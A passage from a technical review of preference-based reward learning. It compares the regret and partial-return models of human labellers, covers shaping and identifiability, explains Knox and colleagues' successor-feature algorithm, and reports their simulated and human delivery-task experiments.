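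Attention can also vary from one comparison to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers whose log-odds of choosing one option (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) equal the difference in reward multiplied by their attention, plus a default leaning. If attention and leanings can differ for every pair, any rewards will fit the data, because the leanings can be chosen to make up for any mismatch. The regret model would have the same problem, since a strong leaning can make the worse segment the more likely choice. If labellers have no leanings and their attention is always above zero, their answers still determine the order of the options, which is enough for the regret proof but not for partial return.

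The researcher can also handle the gamble by asking whether the labeller would rather have 0 or an even chance of 11 or −10, instead of showing a win or a loss. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons between distributions of complete trajectories determine the rewards well enough to find optimal behaviour from the task's starting states. However, it is hard to show a distribution in a short clip, and the labeller has to trust the stated probabilities.

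### A constant added to every reward

Logistic noise doesn't help with the constant-shift problem. Suppose every reward in the grid rises by 2, so that each step has a reward of +1 instead of −1. The partial return of every two-step segment rises by 4, so the difference between any two partial returns stays the same, and so does every preference probability. But the best policy changes from reaching the goal as quickly as possible to avoiding it forever.

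The shift would be harmless if every route from a given state took the same number of steps, because all the totals would then change by the same amount. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, likewise treats constant shifts as harmless only when episode length is fixed or controlled. Wang and colleagues can accept rewards that are right only up to a constant because all their episodes have the same length. In tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, episodes usually vary in length. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of why researchers so often make tasks run for a fixed time.

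Regret does respond to the constant. The example needs a discount factor below 1, since an agent that collected +1 per step forever would otherwise have an infinite return. With γ = 0.9, that return is 10. From a cell next to the goal, the agent can enter the goal or walk into a wall:

| Reward per step | Regret of entering the goal | Regret of hitting the wall | Probability of preferring to enter the goal |
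|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| +1 | 9 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Under the regret model, the best available action in any state has zero regret, even if a constant is added to every reward. Partial return has no built-in reference point, but a researcher can supply one by fixing the absorbing state's reward at zero. If some segments continue past the end of the task, a constant added to the other rewards then no longer cancels when segments are compared.

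Suppose one segment enters the goal in its first step and then spends a step in the absorbing state, while the other takes two steps towards the goal without reaching it. With −1 per step, the partial returns are −1 and −2, and the labeller prefers the first segment with probability 0.73. With +1 per step, they are 1 and 2, and the probability falls to 0.27. Skalse and colleagues obtain a similar reference point by letting labellers compare segments of different lengths, including an empty one with a return of zero. This is why their theorem determines the exact rewards, while the equal-length segments in the definition by Knox and colleagues leave a constant undetermined.

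The remedy adds the assumption that people treat time after the end of a task as worth exactly nothing. A labeller who watches a robot stand idle after a delivery may well count the idle time against it. If the labeller takes off 0.5 for each idle step, the system will infer a reward of −0.5 per step of travel instead of −1. If the labeller takes off more than 1, the inferred reward for each step will be positive and the agent will avoid finishing. The remedy also doesn't resolve the gamble or the short cut when labellers make no mistakes. It still makes a large difference in practice. Knox and colleagues report that partial return performs catastrophically in their grid worlds without a correction for this problem.

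### One-step segments and the discount factor

The partial return of a one-step segment is its immediate reward, which does not depend on the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now and finish, or take nothing now and receive 8 at the next step. With γ = 0.9 the delayed reward is worth 7.2 and the agent should wait. With γ = 0.5 it is worth 4 and the agent should take the 5. A labeller comparing the two first steps gives these answers:

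| Discount factor | Better choice | Regret of taking 5 | Regret of waiting | Probability of preferring to take 5: partial return | Probability of preferring to take 5: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wait | 2.2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Take 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Comparisons by partial return could reveal all three rewards (5, 0 and 8) exactly without settling the choice. Two-step segments would solve the problem here, since the discounted partial return of waiting and then collecting is 8γ. Choosing the discount factor in advance, as Skalse and colleagues do, also works if the chosen value is right. Knox and colleagues consider the problem important because one-step segments are common in language-model training. In 2023, Knox and colleagues added that developers then treat each response as a separate problem, which amounts to setting γ to zero, even in conversations with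 several turns.

The regret model does not recover the discount factor from one-step segments either, but the best action can be found without it. In the example with γ = 0.9, a learning system can reproduce the labeller's answers by giving a reward of −2.2 for taking the 5 and 0 for everything else. Waiting is then best under any discount factor. Knox and colleagues prove that this works in general. When the optimal advantages are used as rewards, the best possible return from every state is zero, so the discount factor does not affect which action is best.

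### Rewards with the same regrets

Rewards of −2.2 and 0 are clearly not the true ones, which were 5, 0 and 8. The identifiability theorem promises the right optimal policies, and many different reward functions can share them. One way to produce such functions is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It starts with any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with zero for the absorbing state. The new reward for a transition from s to s′ is

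r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way as the intermediate values in deterministic regret. Only the potential of the starting state remains. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives this argument and concludes that shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The effect on values and advantages follows directly:

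Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V\*(s) − Φ(s)

A′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = A\*(s, a)

Since the advantages are unchanged, every regret is unchanged, and so is every probability under the regret model. For instance, let Φ be V\* itself in the undiscounted grid. In a cell three steps from the goal, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward | A\* under either reward function |
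|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Into a wall | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The new rewards equal the optimal advantages. A labeller who follows the regret model gives the same answers under both sets of rewards, so those answers can't distinguish the two sets. Comparisons by partial return can distinguish them, because the two-step walks towards and away from the goal both have a partial return of −2 under the original rewards, but 0 and −4 respectively under the new ones.

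Shaping accounts for most of what the advantages leave open. Suppose two reward functions r and r′ have the same optimal advantages, and let Φ be the difference V\* − V′ between their optimal values. The average reward of an action is its Q-value minus the discounted average value of the next state. Writing each Q-value as an advantage plus a state value gives

average r′ = average r + γ · (average Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

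This is the shaping formula again, averaged over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues use it to prove that optimal advantages determine the rewards up to shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the action's average reward. In the gamble, rewards of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss average 0.5, as do rewards of 1 and 0. The gamble has a regret of 0 and the safe choice a regret of 0.5 in both cases, so regret-based comparisons cannot show how high the stakes are.

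### When the environment changes

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where the labellers made their judgments. It can matter a great deal elsewhere, for instance when developers collect comparisons in a simulator and then use the learned rewards on a real robot. Suppose that the chance of winning the gamble falls from 50% to 40%:

| Rewards for a win and a loss | Average at 50% | Average at 40% |
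|---|---|---|
| 11 and −10 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The agent should now play safe if the first pair of rewards is the true one and gamble if the second is. If labellers had really compared by partial return with logistic noise, their answers would have revealed the stakes and therefore the right choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change at all, its learned average reward in the new environment could be any number. This result applies to reward functions that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is no reward to shift between outcomes, although shaping can still cause problems.

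For example, suppose a building has two corridors from a junction to a goal. The left corridor takes three steps and the right takes five, with a reward of −1 per step. The step into the right corridor has an advantage of −2, and every other forward step has an advantage of 0. Now suppose someone locks the door at the end of the left corridor, so an agent that pushes it stays in place. If the system has stored the old advantages as a fixed reward for each state and action, pushing the locked door still has a reward of 0. The agent will push the door forever for a total of 0 rather than take the right corridor for a total of −2. If the system had learned the original reward of −1 per step, the agent would go right.

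Shaping on its own would not have caused this. *Calculus on MDPs* explains that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, provided the reward is calculated from the state the agent actually reaches. An agent that pushed the locked door would then have no change in potential and would receive −1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the 1999 theorem that shaping is essentially the only change to the rewards that preserves the optimal policies in every environment, apart from rescaling them or, in tasks that never end, adding a constant. Comparisons from the old building never show anyone pushing the door and staying in place, so no preference model could extract the reward for that transition from them, and a learning system has to extrapolate.

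Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, have reached similar conclusions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed transition probabilities, demonstrations by an expert whose choices include some randomness determine the rewards only up to shaping and changes to rewards in situations that never arise. The result covers continuous states and actions as well as small grids. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of each action's observed probability can replace the reward when comparing policies in the same environment. Comparing policies under other transition probabilities or another discount factor generally requires further assumptions.

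A designer who cannot rule out the alternative reward functions can still account for them when choosing what to do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies decisions in which several reward functions fit the feedback equally well. If the two pairs of rewards in the changed gamble were the only candidates, playing safe would be the cautious choice, because it could earn at most 0.4 less on average than the better choice, while gambling could earn 1.6 less.

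### Random policies, language models and conflicting goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, optimal policies contain less information than advantages. A move with an advantage of −2 and a move with an advantage of −7 are both simply wrong, and no optimal policy takes either. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for randomness as well as for return, removes this difference. Every reward function then has a single optimal policy, which gives each action a probability that depends on its advantage:

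A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

The values used to compute this advantage include a reward for randomness, and the constant α sets the weight of that reward. If α is 1 and the optimal policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their advantages are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, used this relation to describe every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. There is exactly one such function for each possible shaping term, and it equals α log π\*(a|s) plus that term. Their definition of regret, unlike that of Knox and colleagues, also depends on the policy that produced the segment, but they prove that shaping doesn't change it either. This makes the optimal policy and the advantages interchangeable, which is useful for algorithms that learn a policy directly from comparisons.

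In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the result to language models that reason in several steps. Their training objective penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, so the logarithm compares the two models' probabilities. They argue that the shaping term can affect learning from a limited dataset, though not from unlimited data. In their analysis, a large term keeps the model close to responses like those in the data, while a small one may encourage unfamiliar responses. Developers who learn rewards therefore need some way to fix the rewards' level, such as normalising them or giving the answer "I don't know" a reward of zero, which plays the same role as the zero for the absorbing state. Kim and colleagues do not have to choose a shaping term because it cancels in regret. However, their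 main experiments compare complete training methods, so they cannot show how much of any improvement comes from this cancellation.

All of these results assume that a labeller's answers follow from one reward function. But someone comparing a fast, risky drive with a slow, safe one may be unable to say which is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Each trajectory has a separate score for every goal, and two trajectories are incomparable when neither scores at least as well as the other on every goal. The regret proof relies on ranking all segments in a single order, and this setting has no equivalent step. Learning is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals,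 no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, which would guarantee that any minimum found in training is the lowest overall. Their error bounds therefore include a term that more data does not remove.

The theorem also assumes that labellers calculate regret from the true V\* and Q\*. If their beliefs about what happens next are wrong, a learning system has to separate those beliefs from their goals, a problem that *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses with a different preference model.

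## Learning a reward function with successor features

The identifiability proof assumes that a learning system can calculate every segment's regret under every possible reward function. This is hard in practice because regret depends on V\* and Q\*, which depend on the rewards the system is still learning. In 2022, Knox and colleagues worked around this circularity by estimating V\* and Q\* from a fixed collection of policies.

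### Solving the task inside the training loop

Changing a single reward can alter the best route from every state, so fitting the regret model exactly means solving the task again after every update. Knox and colleagues made 5,000 passes through their data to fit the model, so an exact method would have had to solve the task at least 5,000 times. That is feasible for a grid of 100 cells, but solving the task even once for a walking robot may take a long training run.

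Knox (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, calls this the main downside of the regret model and points out that inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. The simplest inverse reinforcement learning systems guess a reward function, solve the task under it, compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations and revise the guess. Much of the research in that field has gone into reducing the computation this inner loop needs, and Knox and colleagues expect similar progress for regret. Some of the shortcuts won't work for regret, though, because they use an expert's observed choices as a stand-in for optimal behaviour, and comparisons between arbitrary segments don't include an expert.

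### Values as feature totals

The 2022 algorithm separates what a policy leads to from how much the results are worth. It assumes that the reward for a transition is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the transition:

r(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′)

Here φ is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The features are known, and the system has to learn the weights.

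The successor features of a policy π are the feature totals to expect from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards:

ψ^π(s, a) = expected value of [φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

Since the weights are the same at every step, they can come out of the sum, which leaves

Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

Averaging ψ^π(s, a) over the actions the policy might take gives the state's successor features, ψ^π(s), and the state's value is V^π(s) = w · ψ^π(s). Changing the weights w doesn't change the policy's successor features, so the system can compute the policy's new value with a few multiplications.

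For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with an exit to the left of A and a goal to the right of C. Entering either the exit or the goal ends the task. The two features count steps and goals reached, and there is no discounting. One policy always goes right, and another always goes left.

| Starting cell | Always right: steps, goals | Always left: steps, goals |
|---|---|---|
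| A | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

These totals can be computed recursively, like ordinary values. From C, going right takes one step and reaches the goal, so the totals are (1, 1). From B, they are (1, 0) for the first step plus (1, 1) for the rest, and so on. An ordinary policy evaluation method can therefore compute successor features with little modification by treating each feature as a reward.

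Suppose each step has a weight of −1 and the goal has a weight of 10. From A, going right is worth 3 × (−1) + 10 = 7 and going left is worth −1. If the weight of a step changes to −6, going right is worth −8 and going left is worth −6, so going left is better, and the system can compute this without new planning.

### Combining policies

Bagot, Mets and colleagues explain that predicting sums of features instead of sums of rewards allows very efficient transfer between tasks, thanks to a result about generalised policy improvement. Given a collection of policies, an agent can choose the action in each state that has the highest Q-value under any of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the collection, in every state.

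It can be better than all of them. With weights of −6 and 10, the corridor has these values:

| Starting cell | Always right | Always left | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −6 | −6 |
| B | −2 | −12 | −2 |
| C | 4 | −18 | 4 |

The best policy is to take the exit when in A and head for the goal when in B or C. Neither of the two original policies does this, but the higher value in each row equals V\*. In general, the highest value in the collection is a lower bound on V\*, because no policy can do better than an optimal one. The same is true of Q\*.

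### The 2022 algorithm

Knox and colleagues use these lower bounds as estimates of V\* and Q\*. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Collect a set of policies.
2. Estimate the successor features of each policy, for every state and action that the segments contain.
3. Using the current weights, estimate V\*(s) as the highest value of w · ψ^π(s) in the set, and Q\*(s,a) as the highest value of w · ψ^π(s,a).
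4. Subtract the second estimate from the first to get the regret of each transition, add up the regrets in each segment, and compute the loss with the logistic rule.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and go back to step 3.

The first two steps happen only once. When training ends, a standard planning method finds a policy that is optimal under the learned rewards. The learned weights can differ from those of any reward function used to produce the initial policies.

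In the corridor, suppose the true weights are −1 and 10, and a labeller prefers a step right from A to a step left from A. The system's current guess at the weights is −6 and 10. It estimates Q\* at −8 for the step right and −6 for the step left, and V\* at −6, so the estimated regrets are 2 and 0. The labeller's answer therefore has a probability of only 0.12 under the current guess and adds 2.13 to the loss.

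Both segments start in A, so the estimates of V\* cancel and the gap between the scores is

(3w_step + w_goal) − w_step = 2w_step + w_goal

Raising either weight makes the labeller's answer more probable, and raising the step weight has twice the effect. One update by ordinary gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes the step weight from −6 to −5.12 and the other weight from 10 to 10.44. This raises the probability of the labeller's answer to 0.55.

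Other weights that produce the same gap would explain this answer equally well, so the system needs comparisons from other parts of the task to distinguish them.

### Replacing the maximum with a softmax

The maximum in step 3 complicates gradient-based training. As the step weight in the corridor falls from −1 to −6, the best policy from A changes at −5, where both policies are worth −5. The estimate of V\* has a kink there and no well-defined gradient. Knox and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a weighted average of all the policies' values, with the most weight on the best policies.

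The formula for these weights in their paper appears to contain a mistake. If v_i is the value of policy i and T is a temperature, the formula is

(v_i)^(1/T) / (Σ_j v_j)^(1/T)

This is not a softmax, and it fails in simple cases. For values of −8 and −6 and a temperature of 0.5, it gives the worse policy a weight of 0.33 and the better one 0.18, and these weights don't add up to 1. With the temperature of 0.001 that Knox and colleagues report using, policies worth 7 and 3 would both have weights so close to zero that the estimate would be practically zero too.

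The standard softmax formula avoids these problems:

exp(v_i/T) / Σ_j exp(v_j/T)

*A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, Hatgis-Kessell's honours thesis, describes the same algorithm and refers to a low-temperature softmax, so this is probably the intended formula. For values of −8 and −6, the weighted average is −6.24 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly −6 at 0.001. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so the estimates are still lower bounds.

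### Negative regret

True regret is never negative, but the algorithm's estimate of it can be. The difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low, and the estimate of Q\* can be higher than the estimate of V\*.

Suppose that the set contains a single policy, which leaves by the exit from A and heads for the goal from B and C. This is a reasonable policy to have in the set, because it is optimal for weights of −6 and 10. If the weights are actually −1 and 10, the estimates are these:

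| Move | Estimate of V\* | Estimate of Q\* | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from A | −1 | 7 | −8 | 0 |
| Left from A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Right from B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The policy would leave from A, so the estimate of V\* there is −1. The estimate of Q\* for going right is 7, the total reward from taking one step to B and then following the policy to the goal. With only one policy in the set, estimated regret is the negated advantage under that policy. As in MacGlashan and colleagues' work on human trainers, this advantage is positive when an action improves on what the policy would have done.

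The error does no harm when both segments are single steps from A, because the gap of 8 between the two moves is correct, but it matters when the segments start in different places. A labeller who follows the regret model has no preference between going right from A and going right from B, since both are optimal. With the estimated values, however, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the move from A is 0.9997. If the labeller declares a tie, this adds 4.0 to the loss instead of 0.69, even though the weights are correct, and training will move them away from their true values.

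The 2022 algorithm estimates V\*(s) and Q\*(s,a) by taking separate maxima. One way to prevent negative regret would be to estimate V\*(s) as the highest estimate of Q\*(s,a) over all actions in that state. This is still a lower bound on V\*, and in the example it gives the correct regret for all three moves. Even with this change, estimated regret would be unreliable if none of the policies continued well after a good move.

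### What the algorithm needs besides comparisons

A learning system that uses this algorithm needs four things that the labellers' answers don't provide. Knox and colleagues tested it mainly on a delivery task, in which a van drives around a grid of 100 cells, and supplied them as follows:

| Requirement | What they supplied in the delivery task |
|---|---|
| Features in which the reward is linear | Six features that match the parts of the true reward |
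| The environment's dynamics, or data from it | A fully known grid |
| A varied set of policies | Optimal policies for 70 random reward functions |
| A discount factor | 0.999 |

The true reward in the delivery task has six parts: −1 for ordinary road, −2 for brick, +1 for a coin, −1 for a roadblock, −50 for hitting a sheep and +50 for reaching the destination. The system was given these six features and had to learn only their weights, which made the task much easier. But if a labeller also disliked sharp turns, no choice of the six weights could represent that.

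In a small grid, a designer could avoid this problem by giving every possible transition its own feature. A grid of 100 cells with four moves in each would need up to 400 weights. The system could then represent any reward function, but it would have to learn about each transition separately, so what it learned about hitting one sheep would not carry over to the others.

For larger tasks, Knox and colleagues suggest taking features from a neural network. Developers could train the network on side tasks, such as predicting the next state, inferring which action led from one state to another, or estimating how much time passed between them, and then use the activity in its second-to-last layer as the features. They could also train a reward network with the partial return model first and use its second-to-last layer in the same way. Bagot and colleagues note that recent work on successor features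 has replaced learned features with a well-chosen set of base rewards, which makes learning much more stable but loses the flexibility to handle rewards outside that set.

Computing successor features requires information about where each policy leads. In the delivery task, the system could calculate this from the map. If the dynamics are unknown, it needs enough experience of the environment to estimate the feature totals for every policy in the set. Learning rewards with the partial return model doesn't require this information, although the agent will later need some knowledge or experience of the environment to learn a policy.

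*PsiPhi-Learning* suggests a way to learn features and successor features together from demonstrations. Its inverse reinforcement learning method uses the behaviour of several agents to learn a shared set of features, along with each agent's successor features and weights. The method does not require the agents' rewards or goals, and the agents can vary widely in expertise.

**Policies.** The set of policies limits which reward functions the system can judge correctly. Suppose that the set for the corridor contains only the policy of always going left. The estimate of Q\* for going right from A then assumes that the agent will turn round and take two steps back to the exit. The gap between going right and going left becomes

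3w_step − w_step = 2w_step

The goal weight no longer appears. If a labeller prefers going right because of the goal, the system will learn that steps have a positive reward, and an agent trained on that reward may wander forever.

Knox and colleagues built their set by choosing each of the six weights at random from −50, −10, −2, −1, 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50. For each reward function, they computed an optimal policy that chooses at random among equally good actions, and kept its successor features if they were new. They stopped after 300 reward functions in a row had produced nothing new. They then removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward, to make the test harder and more realistic. On the main delivery task, this left 70 reward functions.

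Removing these policies makes errors more likely, including negative regrets, but the estimates under the true reward can still be correct. As the corridor shows, several imperfect policies can together give the correct values if each is best in a different part of the task.

Knox and colleagues think that a good set of policies should be varied and include some that do reasonably well under the reward functions that come up during training. Besides random sampling, they suggest spacing the reward functions evenly or learning policies from demonstrations. The system could also find an optimal policy for its current guess at the reward function and add it to the set. This would bring back only some of the inner loop's computation, because the system would do it only occasionally, and it would improve the system's estimates for the reward functions it was considering.

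The delivery task has no discounting, but some of the policies never finish it. If every step has a reward of −1, such a policy has a return of minus infinity. A discount factor of 0.999 changes this to −1,000 but has little effect on policies that finish quickly. For example, the return of a ten-step route changes only from −10 to −9.96. The effect would be larger in a task where good behaviour takes thousands of steps.

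Knox and colleagues also used the true reward function to tune the training settings for both preference models. They simulated answers for the same delivery task and adjusted the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and, for regret, the softmax temperature. A developer who doesn't know the true reward function could tune these settings on an invented one, but the resulting settings might not suit the real task as well.

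### Unstable training and computing cost

When Knox and colleagues trained the regret model, the loss would fall to a low level, jump up and fall again, so they kept the weights from the pass with the lowest loss. They saw no sign of overfitting with only six weights, but for more complex reward functions they recommend using held-out comparisons to choose when to stop training.

They did not identify the cause of the jumps. Policies that never finish may contribute. With a discount factor of 0.999, such a policy's discounted step count is 1,000, so a small change in the weight of ordinary road changes its value a lot. If that weight rises from −0.4 to +0.1, driving around forever becomes worth 100, twice as much as reaching the destination. The optimiser could make a change this large in a single update. A comparison in which the labeller preferred reaching the destination could then add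 about 50 to the loss.

Training is also slower than with partial return. To estimate the regret of one transition, the system evaluates up to 70 policies for V\* and 70 for Q\*, with six multiplications for each. That is up to 840 multiplications, compared with six for the transition's reward, and the softmax adds more. The system must also compute the successor features before training. Knox and colleagues consider the extra computation acceptable if it reduces the number of answers needed from people. They also suggest combining the algorithm with active learning, in which the system chooses the most informative pairs for people to compare. They released their code so that others could build on it.

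As evidence that the approach could scale, they point to a 2020 method by Brown and colleagues that has similar requirements and works on more complex tasks. However, no one seems to have scaled up the regret algorithm itself since then. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were still using the 2022 version in April 2026, again only in grid worlds. Other researchers have found ways to avoid the inner loop. Hatgis-Kessell credits a 2023 method by Hejna and Sadigh with overcoming the computing limits in complex robotics tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from comparisons, does not require modeling V\* and Q\* after every update.

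## The first tests, with simulated and human labels

The successor-feature algorithm let Knox and colleagues compare the two preference models in practice. They began with simulated labellers, which follow a preference model exactly, and then recruited human labellers.

### Simulated labellers

Knox and colleagues generated 100 random variations of the delivery task, on grids from 5 by 3 to 10 by 15 cells. Each grid had one destination and randomly placed good cells, bad cells and cells that ended the task in failure. Moves were deterministic. Each segment consisted of three random moves from a random cell.

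Both preference models used the same pairs of segments, but each learned from its own simulated labeller. One labeller compared segments by partial return and the other by regret, both using the true rewards. After fitting a reward function to the answers, the researchers computed the best policy under it and measured that policy's return under the true rewards. On their scale, moving at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks ended with a near-optimal policy:

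| Comparisons | Both models | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

With 300 comparisons, regret succeeded in 97 tasks and partial return in 86. Regret succeeded in 90 tasks with 100 comparisons, while partial return needed 1,000 to do as well. Knox and colleagues tested every dataset size with labellers whose mistakes followed the logistic rule and with labellers that made none. Regret's advantage in return was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 12 of these 14 tests, all except the two with only three comparisons.

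Part of this advantage arises because the simulated labeller must already have solved the task to calculate regret, so its answers reflect what would happen after the segment ends. The result shows that regret-based answers are more informative, but it can't show whether people give them.

The datasets also included some segments that end early, because otherwise adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the preferences predicted by the partial return model. When Knox and colleagues repeated the test without these segments, the partial return model did worse and the regret model did about as well as before.

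### Longer segments and random results

Three moves is a very short clip, so Knox and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 20 moves in 30 of the random tasks. When the labellers made no mistakes, regret did better with clips of up to six moves, and better or about equally well at ten. At 20 moves the two models did nearly equally well, with partial return sometimes slightly better. When the labellers made mistakes, regret generally did better, though partial return occasionally beat it by a small margin.

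The gap narrowed mostly because partial return improved as segments became longer, while regret improved only slightly or not at all. Partial return probably improved because 20 moves cover much of a task on a small grid, so the segment includes many of the consequences that a three-move clip cuts off. In a task that takes thousands of steps, a 20-step segment would still leave out most of the consequences.

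Knox and colleagues also tested tasks with random results, on grids of 5 by 5 cells. Each had one safe cell with a reward of 50 and between one and seven risky cells, where the agent had an even chance of a win or a loss. Each model had 3,000 comparisons to learn from. The table shows how many of ten tasks ended with a near-optimal policy:

| Win, loss | Average | Regret | Partial return, no mistakes | Partial return, with mistakes |
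|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000, −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100, −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Two of these rows were easy for partial return. When a win is worth only 1, even winning is worse than the safe cell, so the order of the outcomes is enough to identify the right choice. When the average is 49.5, the gamble is worth almost exactly as much as the safe cell, so a wrong choice loses little return. In the other two rows, the right choice depends on how large the win and the loss are, and partial return failed in all 20 tasks when the labeller made no mistakes.

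Mistakes helped in only one of those two rows. In both, the outcomes differ by at least 50, so a labeller that follows the logistic rule would practically never get the comparison wrong, and its answers contain almost no information about the size of the stakes. Partial return's success in the last row may be due more to the details of training than to the labels.

### Learning with the wrong model

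In all these tests, the learning system used the same preference model as the labeller. Knox and colleagues also tested each model on labels generated by the other. Both did worse than on their own labels, but the regret model did worse on partial-return labels than the partial return model did on regret labels. Knox and colleagues conclude that the regret model may be more sensitive to labellers who don't follow it.

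They are not worried by this, because the people in their study did not appear to follow partial return. But those people did not follow regret exactly either. The swap tested only one kind of departure from regret, so it does not show how well the regret model works with labellers who depart from it in other ways, for example by misjudging the best route.

### The delivery study

For the human study, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The researchers presented the rewards as sums of money and told participants to maximise the delivery van's financial outcome. The participants practised on maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove the van twice on the map used in the study. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. For each pair, they could choose either segment, call the two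 the same, or answer "can't tell", which the researchers left out of the data.

The researchers designed the task to make bad moves easy to spot but the best route usually hard to find. This made it a fairer test of the regret model, which assumes that labellers recognise optimal behaviour.

They removed 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules. They removed another 35 who at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, or about 36 per person.

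In the first round, Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. The partial return model performed so badly when trained on the answers that they ran a second round solely to improve its performance. The new pairs included segments that reached the end of the task at different times. The first round supplied 1,437 of the 1,812 comparisons, which leaves 375 for the second, but the paper reports 311.

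### Predicting people's answers

Knox and colleagues first checked whether people's answers depended on anything besides partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more. The correlation was about 0.3, which was very unlikely to be due to chance and which the partial return model cannot explain.

They then measured how well each formula predicted the answers, using the true rewards and fitting only a scaling factor (or, for the logistic-linear model, its three weights). They fitted these parameters on nine tenths of the data and tested them on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth was held out. The last column converts each loss into the probability that would produce the same loss if it were assigned to every actual answer.

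| Preference model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Logistic-linear | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither predicted them well, partly because many of the pairs were close calls or cases where the models predicted different answers. Every answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the loss under any of these formulas. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, made no difference, perhaps because the researchers had already removed the people most likely to answer carelessly.

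The fitted weights of the logistic-linear model show where people departed from regret. Scaled so that the largest is 1, they compare with the simpler models as follows:

| | Start state's value | Partial return | End state's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers | −0.53 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |

People gave the end state almost exactly the weight that regret requires, but gave the start state only about half the required weight. Knox and colleagues point out that these weights are closer to those of regret than to those of partial return. They are also about halfway between the weights of regret and those of expected return, which models a labeller who forgets to account for the start state.

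In the earlier example of two walks in a grid, one walk starts ten steps from the goal and heads towards it, while the other starts three steps from the goal and heads away. With the weights before scaling (−0.18, 0.34 and 0.32), the walk towards the goal wins only 57% of the time. It would win 80% of the time if the start and end states had weights of −0.34 and 0.34, matching the size of the partial return's weight. People seem to give a segment some credit for starting in a good place.

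### Policies learned from people's answers

To see how much data each model needed, Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 comparisons into equal parts and trained on each part separately. The p-values in the table compare the returns of the resulting policies:

| Comparisons in each part | Near-optimal policies | p |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | More often with regret | 0.076 |
| 36 | More often with regret | 0.003 |
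| 91 | More often with regret | 0.007 |
| 181 | Always, with both models | 0.028 |
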